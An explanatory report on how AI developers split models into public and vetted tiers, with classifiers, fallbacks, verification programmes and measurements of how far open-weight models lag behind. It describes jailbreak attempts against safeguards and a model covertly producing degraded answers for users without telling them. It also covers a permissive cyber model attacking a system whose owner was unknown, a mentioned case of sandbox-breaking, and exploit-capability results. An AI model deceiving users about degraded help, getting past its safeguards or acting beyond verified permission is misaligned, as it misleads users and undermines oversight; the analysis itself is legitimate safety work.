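# Capability gaps between enterprise and public AI model tiers, and their effects on safety

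## What model tiers are and how they differ

AI developers offer their strongest language models in tiers, so two people can ask the same model the same question and get different answers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how this happened with a request for a working demonstration of a software flaw that the software's makers had already announced. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, got either a notice flagging the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a script that checks whether a system runs an affected version. A security worker whom OpenAI had vetted got the demonstration.

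Both outcomes are defensible because the demonstration is dual use, equally suited to protection and harm. The owner of a repaired system runs it to check that the repair works, but an intruder could run it against systems that haven't been repaired. The wording of the request doesn't show whether it came from an owner or an intruder, so OpenAI assesses the sender instead.

The public tier is the version of a model that anyone can use, free or paid, with the developer's standard safeguards. A restricted tier is open only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Developers often call this trusted access. The capability gap is the difference between what users of two tiers can get done, whatever causes it. The safeguard gap is the part of that difference, if any, that comes from different refusals and filters on the same underlying model, as in the security worker's case.

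### The safeguards on the public tier

Classifiers do much of the filtering. These are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge risky. A blocked request isn't always refused. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with a fallback for requests that the classifiers flag as touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. These requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Its early figures showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between professions because most requests about biology and chemistry fell back. A biochemist, for example, might have been switched to the weaker model for most requests.

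Some users try to get past the classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible.

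Developers fear that a successful jailbreak will provide uplift, which is help beyond what a person could get from other available sources. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes an anecdote about Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who used a restricted company model. One evening they asked it to find flaws that let an outsider run commands on someone else's machine, and by the next morning it had produced a complete, working attack. They were still engineers at an AI company, so the anecdote doesn't show what a layperson could do.

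All of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on servers it controls. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that nobody can recall such a model, so one careless release anywhere creates a risk everywhere, indefinitely. Restrictions can therefore matter only for as long as open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones.

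### Four ways in which tiers differ

The most obvious difference between tiers is the strength of the model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's public model was Claude Opus 4.6 and its restricted one was Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues tested both on already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser, measuring how often each produced a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 took full control of none. Removing every filter from Opus 4.6 would not have closed this gap, because the model had little of the ability to begin with.

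Refusals are a separate matter, and they have two sources. Classifiers sit outside the model, while the model itself also learns in training to decline certain requests. The figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) make it possible to separate the effects. OpenAI assembled a set of advanced and risky security requests and counted how many each version completed:

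| Version | Who can use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anyone | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the outside filters removed | Approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on Sol and trained to refuse less | Approved users with more specialised work | 95.0% |

Removing the filters therefore gained a defender half a percentage point on requests of this kind, and nearly all the remaining refusals came from the model's training. In routine defensive work, however, OpenAI says the outside filters do interfere with legitimate requests, and it recommends the unfiltered Sol to most defenders.

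The more permissive models were not always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of turning known flaws into exploits, but did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was mainly meant to be more permissive, and OpenAI did not expect it to outperform the ordinary GPT-5.5 in every area.

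Two model tiers can differ greatly in capability even when they share the same weights. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together, and both are the same underlying model. It gave vetted organisations Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and described that model's cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any in the world. Fable 5, with its classifiers set to block, made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. The testers did not try to evade the safeguards, so this result applies only to users who don't try either. The gap nearly disappears on tasks where the classifiers seldom intervene. Fable 5.2, a later public version, scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, while the restricted-access version of the same model scored 75.3%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the difference comes from tasks where Fable's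 safeguards intervene.

The kind of gap a developer builds between tiers affects security. Getting past every safeguard on Opus 4.6 gave a user only what Opus 4.6 could do. A Fable model, though public, already has abilities close to those of Mythos, so a user who gets past its safeguards can use those abilities for as long as the bypass works.

Price and usage limits can also separate users of an identical model. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and $40 per million output tokens, and a faster mode costs twice as much. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks and then charge for each use until it had more computing capacity. A larger budget lets a user do more with the same model because searching for software flaws takes repeated attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on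 OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug, cost less than $50, but nobody could have identified that run beforehand. A user with $50 could pay for only a few such runs.

Finally, tiers differ in what records the developer keeps. Logging doesn't change the model's abilities, but it affects what a user can do unnoticed. From June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar strength, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. It allows an exception for Mythos 5.2, so some of the users with the fewest filters currently leave no stored record with Anthropic. Some customers in its verification programme for security teams already had zero data retention, a contract under which the developer does not store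 requests and answers. Eligible ones can keep it until Anthropic finishes a system that runs automated monitoring on data in the customer's own storage.

### Enterprise customers and vetted users

"Enterprise" is a commercial category. Higher-priced plans often offer a stronger model or more use of it. Approval for sensitive work depends instead on who the user is, which systems they plan to work on, and whether they have permission to work on them.

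At the June 2026 launch, access to Mythos 5 depended on approval rather than payment. Anthropic's enterprise customers and individual programmers paying by the token both got Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5 cost the same per token as Fable 5. Approval can also cover a single field, so restricted access works more like a set of separate permissions than a series of levels. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place.

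A user also does not have to be large or rich to win approval. OpenAI opens Daybreak, its programme for security work, to approved individuals as well as organisations. It has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists the intended recipients as state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. Approved users and big customers still overlap a good deal, since the firms that run the world's most important software tend to be big customers. The first users of Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

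### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

Developers have held back language models for safety reasons since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. The model wrote passable prose, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce disinformation, so it published four sizes in stages between February and November, from the smallest, with 124 million parameters, to the largest, with about 1.5 billion. Four research partners got early access, according to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In August, OpenAI said that combining staged release with sharing with partners was likely to be a foundation of responsible publication in AI.

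Students outside OpenAI replicated GPT-2 before the company had released the full version. When the largest size came out in November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and conceded that motivated people can replicate a language model without any release. The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have helped or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output of such systems improved.

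*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the theory for a different approach. Shevlane argues that size was a crude control for GPT-2, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who had downloaded a copy could alter it. He thought that publishing part of a dual-use system cannot, in general, separate good uses from bad ones, because people who know too little cannot use it at all and people who know enough can use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they were concerned about offensive answers. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and get the full system.

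Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them the model itself. Shevlane compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and applies two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may do what, either through software, such as a filter on answers, or through procedures, such as vetting users and refusing those who want the system for a forbidden purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or copying it to escape the use controls. Because the developer keeps the model, it can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had approved users and a list of permitted, forbidden and case-by-case uses. He also foresaw tiered access for different types of user, and today's combination of classifiers and vetting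 follows his scheme closely.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. It gave access to partners in a security initiative described in its *Claude Project Glasswing*, including large technology and security companies, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with up to $100 million in free credits available across the group. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools had, but thought attackers might gain first if developers released the models carelessly. A restricted release would let defenders start on the most important systems before others could use models of similar strength.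 Fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were fully repaired.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling its product too dangerous to sell. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that such claims are a great way to create buzz, then looked for the OpenBSD bug himself. He found a fix made a few weeks earlier, in code that was indeed about 27 years old. That confirms only one of the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported, but Willison judged the caution warranted, and he also quoted maintainers of the Linux kernel and the widely used program curl who had seen AI-assisted bug reports go from rubbish to real findings.

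A week later, OpenAI responded to the same risk with a looser arrangement, adding tiers to an existing programme for verified defenders so that stricter verification unlocked more permissive tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Mythos Preview, which roughly 40 organisations were then getting. Anthropic did not offer the public a model of Mythos Preview's class until it released Fable 5 in June. Its tiers differed in model strength during those two months, and mainly in safeguards after Fable 5 launched.

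RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, treats tiered access as the consolidation of a practice that began with GPT-2. That is fair with respect to staged release and selected partners, but the means of control has changed. OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly close a user's account. This control covers only people who get access through the developer, and it places great trust in those who are approved. Whether tiering makes anyone safer depends partly on whether it moves risk elsewhere, as people without approval use open-weight models, break the public tier's safeguards or buy resold access. It also depends on whether tiering concentrates risk among approved users, who have the most capable tools with the fewest safeguards.

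## How Anthropic and OpenAI divide access

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic restricts access mainly by subject, sending the public's sensitive requests to an older model and lifting that restriction for approved organisations one field at a time. OpenAI restricts access mainly by user, with levels of approval at which particular models refuse fewer requests. The capability gap a person faces depends on these rules, and for a few days in June 2026 some of Anthropic's users could not tell that they faced one.

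### How Anthropic handles a flagged request

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, four kinds of request could trigger its new classifiers. The launch announcement listed three: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The fourth, help with building advanced AI models, appeared in the system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes with each major release. At first, it worked differently from the other three.

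In the large majority of sessions, no classifier fired, and users got effectively what users of the restricted Claude Mythos 5 would have got. When one fired in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app displayed a notice naming that model. Many businesses send requests to the model from their own software, through Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason. To have another model answer instead, the business's programmers must write their own fallback or switch on one that Anthropic runs. A student whose chemistry question was flagged would therefore get a somewhat weaker answer in the Claude app, but might get none in another company's tutoring program.

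*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, then recalculated the scores, counting every fallback as a failure. The overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied the correct answer to more than a third of the questions. Because these are exam questions, most of the diversions were probably false positives, but they did the user little harm because the older model could answer the questions too.

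Performance drops more on harder work when safeguards divert it from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks were different. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic wanted the classifiers to catch nearly everything, it found that Fable 5 with its fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

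The fallback relies on the second model being weaker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains that Anthropic can let Opus 4.8 respond to the riskiest requests because it lacks the ability to complete them. Mythos, by contrast, needed just 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic designed the cybersecurity classifiers to catch not only exploits but also other stages of an intrusion, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. It set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for its other models, which gives more assurance but also produces more false positives.

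Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 were least selective in biology. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it kept those blocks on Fable 5. It added the fallback for most other requests in biology and chemistry because it no longer trusted the narrow blocks to be enough. One of its tests helps explain why. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, were each paired with someone skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

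The sample was only six teams, and the task was protective. Still, the result is relevant to the outcome Anthropic most wants to prevent, a model that can replace the few experts a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of that threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

The distillation classifier protects both the public and Anthropic's business by making it harder for a rival to collect enough of Fable's answers to train a nearly equal model and release it without safeguards. When Anthropic suspects such collection, it supplies Opus 4.8's answers instead, which should be less useful as training material.

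Anthropic loosened the biology filter within two months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company rewrote the rules that tell the classifier which content to allow and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results got through far more often. Anthropic kept virology and toxicology behind the filter because their legitimate and dangerous uses overlap closely. Making a live vaccine, for instance, involves growing the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. If Anthropic still considered the model safe after this change, most of the original fallbacks were presumably unnecessary for safety.

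### The limits that users could not see

The safeguard on AI development did not use a fallback at first. Fable 5 still answered requests that looked like work on building frontier language models, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse without telling users. The policy covered tasks such as designing AI chips or the systems that spread a model's training over many machines. It was one paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Anthropic has since replaced that paragraph, but Willison (2026) quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

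Anthropic listed three ways of weakening the answers. It could alter the user's prompt, add steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retrain a small set of the model's parameters. In the passage Willison quoted, the company estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The revised card still explains that Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Keeping a block secret could help Anthropic avoid aiding rivals, because a rival who sees the block knows to rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

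However, the hidden limit would have harmed honest users near the boundary. A researcher who received poor training code could not have told a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake or reported a false positive, so Anthropic would have lost one of its best ways of finding false positives. Anyone who compared Fable with another model on such tasks would have measured the hidden limit along with the model's ability.

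Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5 quickly drew criticism from people who disagree about much else. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several responses. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this underhand way, and described Anthropic as anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strongly supported the claim that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Critics also worried about the effect on academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

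Anthropic ended the secrecy a day after the launch. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The next day's revision of the system card describes an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. In a post from its developer account, which Willison quoted, Anthropic promised that users would see the switch every time and that the API would return a reason.

The restriction remained, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. In a note added to his launch-day Interconnects essay, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited the company for changing quickly but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust. In a follow-up, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he accepted that a new model would have false positives and that a company may degrade its own product. Now that the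 limits were disclosed, he could test whether they affected his work and plan around them. He still found it a sign of concentrated power that a company could treat users this way and keep leading the market.

The visible fallback addresses Lambert's complaint better than Howard's. Outside researchers now know when they are getting the weaker model, but Anthropic's own researchers can still use the stronger one for the same work. The largest capability gap on this subject was between Anthropic and everyone else.

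### Mythos as a set of permissions

In June, Anthropic lifted different safeguards on Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing's members than for selected biologists, so neither group had a higher tier of access than the other. A Glasswing engineer who asked about designing a virus would presumably have faced the same safeguards as a member of the public, as would an approved biologist who asked for an exploit.

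Anthropic had formalised both routes by the time it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations to a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, depending on their work. Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they differ only in their safeguards, mostly those for biology and cybersecurity.

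Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the public version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks doesn't establish this, because either a more accurate filter or a more lenient one would block fewer requests. Fable still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research.

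Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. Users want a capable fallback model, but the developer needs it to be bad at the dangerous parts of the work. As newer Opus models improve at hacking, Anthropic must either keep an older one in service or rely more on the new one's safeguards.

A security team can also win approval without using Mythos, because Anthropic has extended the Cyber Verification Program to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Judging by one of the company's tests, a team using Opus would lose fairly little in routine bug-finding. Anthropic asked its models to rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. The gap may be wider on new flaws. A security firm that Anthropic does not name reported that every other frontier model it tried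 missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Defenders would most like to find those bugs first, because an attacker with an ordinary model will not find them either.

Enterprise customers can buy one route to Mythos. Pogorelec notes that companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a product called Claude Security even if they are outside the verification programme. Claude Security scans code for flaws, watches for new ones as the code changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The customer benefits from the strong model but can use it only for this defensive work. In Shevlane's terms, Anthropic has replaced a procedural control, vetting the user, with a software control.

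This is a partial exception to the rule that access to the restricted tier depends on approval rather than payment. A company with an enterprise contract can have Mythos inspect its code, while an independent programmer on the public tier gets Fable with its filters on. The effect on safety depends on how well the product limits customers to its intended tasks.

### OpenAI's levels of trusted access

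OpenAI's scheme looked more like a ladder. In May 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of what it called Trusted Access for Cyber:

- **GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards**, for everyone.
- **GPT-5.5 with trusted access**, for vetted defenders. The classifiers refused less, so that users could analyse malware, take apart compiled programs and check repairs. They still blocked the theft of passwords, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems.
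- **GPT-5.5-Cyber**, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It permitted the most and came with stronger checks on the user and the account.

OpenAI illustrated its access levels with two linked requests. The first asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which only a vetted defender could get. The second asked the model to try that demonstration on a live system by making the system run a harmless command to report its software. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but offered to help the user check whether their own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool, used it to break into a local test system, and retrieved the system's details.

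The second request gave a target's address but no information about who owned it. GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead anyway, so any assurance that the user had permission had to come from checks outside the conversation, such as vetting, the agreed scope of use and monitoring. These checks matter more when the model is more permissive.

OpenAI chose these examples and showed one answer from each version, so they illustrate what the company intended rather than how often each level refuses. They also show why account security matters, since a thief who takes over an approved account gains its permissions. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to the most permissive models to turn on login protections that resist phishing (the use of fake messages or websites to steal credentials). Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems had equivalent protection.

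### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI has since reorganised this access under Daybreak, its suite of security products. Blue is the level it recommends to most security teams, for work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to incidents. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled research on flaws. The help page that OpenAI maintained in late November 2026 set out what each level unlocks:

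| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation holds Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
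| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals aged 18 or over, enterprises, governments | Organisations only |

Blue approval currently doesn't loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, so a freelance security researcher who has passed OpenAI's checks faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has passed none. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. The safeguard gap on the newest models is therefore between approved organisations and everyone else, including individuals with Blue approval. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but generally not on GPT-6 Astra, which is from the same generation, so a model's age doesn't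 fully determine whether Blue has an effect.

Even where Blue applies, its effect depends on the task, and users should notice it mostly in everyday defensive work. On Amazon's cloud service, Blue corresponds to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and Red to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The two models differed widely in OpenAI's count of completed risky requests.

An organisation with Red can use GPT-5.6-Cyber but needs further approval for GPT-6-Cyber. To use GPT-6-Cyber through the API, it must also connect from network addresses it has registered, so a stolen API key would be of little use on a thief's own computer.

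After a company is approved, an administrator must enable Daybreak for chosen employees or projects, and the user must then select it for each request. The same engineer may therefore use both the public and restricted tiers of the same model. This helps companies avoid accidentally loosening safeguards elsewhere in the business. For example, if a bank's security team wins approval and the bank also runs a customer chatbot on OpenAI's models, the chatbot should keep its standard safeguards.

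OpenAI reinforces this with rules on who may benefit. Approved organisations may not resell Daybreak access, pass other people's requests through it, build it into a product or let customers use it. They may test a system they do not own only with explicit permission. A security consultancy can use Red to examine a client's network if the client agrees, but it can't give the client access to the model, evidently because OpenAI has checked the consultancy but not its customers. OpenAI directs firms that want to offer such services to outsiders to a separate partner programme.

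OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, and approval does not include zero data retention. Reviewers consider the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen security for others. A maintainer of widely used software can meet that last criterion more easily than a company that wants only to protect itself.

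## How long the restricted models stay ahead of downloadable ones

Vetting of this kind keeps an ability among approved users only until someone publishes an open-weight model that matches it. Most measurements from 2026 found that open-weight models lag three to seven months behind closed models in reaching the same level of ability. During that lag, Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in its Firefox browser in a single month, but a repair protects people only once it reaches them.

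### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, researchers pick a level of ability, usually a test score, and compare the dates on which a closed model and an open-weight model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and Raschka put the lag at 93 days.

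Both figures are correct. For 64 days, only closed models had that score. On 3 December, the best downloadable ability was 93 days old, and that age grows daily until somebody publishes stronger weights.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts from when the public could first use the closed model, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for two months before the public got Fable 5, so a lag counted from Fable 5's launch leaves out those two months.

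Safeguards can also lower the closed model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis tested the public version of Fable 5, with its fallbacks. An open-weight model that matches Fable on such a test could still be behind Mythos.

### The measurements

Epoch AI, a research group, measures the general lag with an index that merges many tests into one score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch index for cybersecurity alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These are their results, with Raschka's:

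| Date | Source | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

Epoch AI's two general figures are averages over several models, and the scores behind them are imprecise. In May the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models that spring, Epoch gave a plausible range of 148 to 159 points. That range is wider than the gap, so the change from three months to four may mean very little.

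AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge and others to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models of February. In the second kind, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI thinks one of these attacks, on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

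AISI puts less weight on the second result. It had few such networks, and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

AISI's earlier internal tests showed a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag narrowed on AISI's tests, but the newer figure is based on two models. AISI warned that open-weight developers might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

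Downloadable models have since come close to restricted ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new simulated networks with stronger defences, on which the two models performed about equally. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. This measurement is the most relevant to a restricted tier because Mythos 5 was itself restricted.

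### Why the figures do not form a trend

The lag changed less dramatically than the table suggests, where it appears to double in the year to October 2026 and then halve by December. Barry's figure is for hacking by GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, while Raschka's is for the general ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A model can be close behind in one ability and far behind in another. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment of its hacking ability in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Exploit writing accounted for some of the difference. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while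 the most capable models did so 20 times on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that if Kimi K3 had learned from Claude's answers, Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most exploits out of its training data.

Hacking isn't always the weaker subject for downloadable models, though. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits. A researcher who used only CyberGym would have found no lag behind those two models.

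Developers can also lengthen the lag on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured that model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. Other developers may not do this, so defenders can't count on it.

The choice of tests affects general measurements too. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can leak into training data by accident. The longer lag is probably closer to what users would find on unfamiliar work.

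The lag fluctuates because developers release major open-weight models at irregular intervals. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024. On Raschka's slightly different index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out a month later.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that extending a line through such points can mislead. In June he extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka measured the 93-day lag on 3 December, the date on which the index trend had predicted zero.

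The best planning figure for hacking ability is therefore a lead of about four to seven months. This figure can't be applied to biology, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and none of these measurements isolates how much a model helps with dangerous biological work.

### What defenders do with the lead

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, which AISI calls preparation time. The head start began in April 2026, but it is harder to say when it ended. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They point to GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August with weak safeguards.

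Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Barry's measurement is less alarming. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release, the best closed models were those of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But by November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the newer Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. The lead over open-weight models therefore lasted between just under five and seven months.

OpenAI ended Anthropic's exclusive lead much sooner with a closed model, GPT-5.5, which it released to the public on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of hacking tests and to the absence of any catastrophe after its launch. GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers behind safeguards, so its release didn't give attackers as much freedom as published weights would have.

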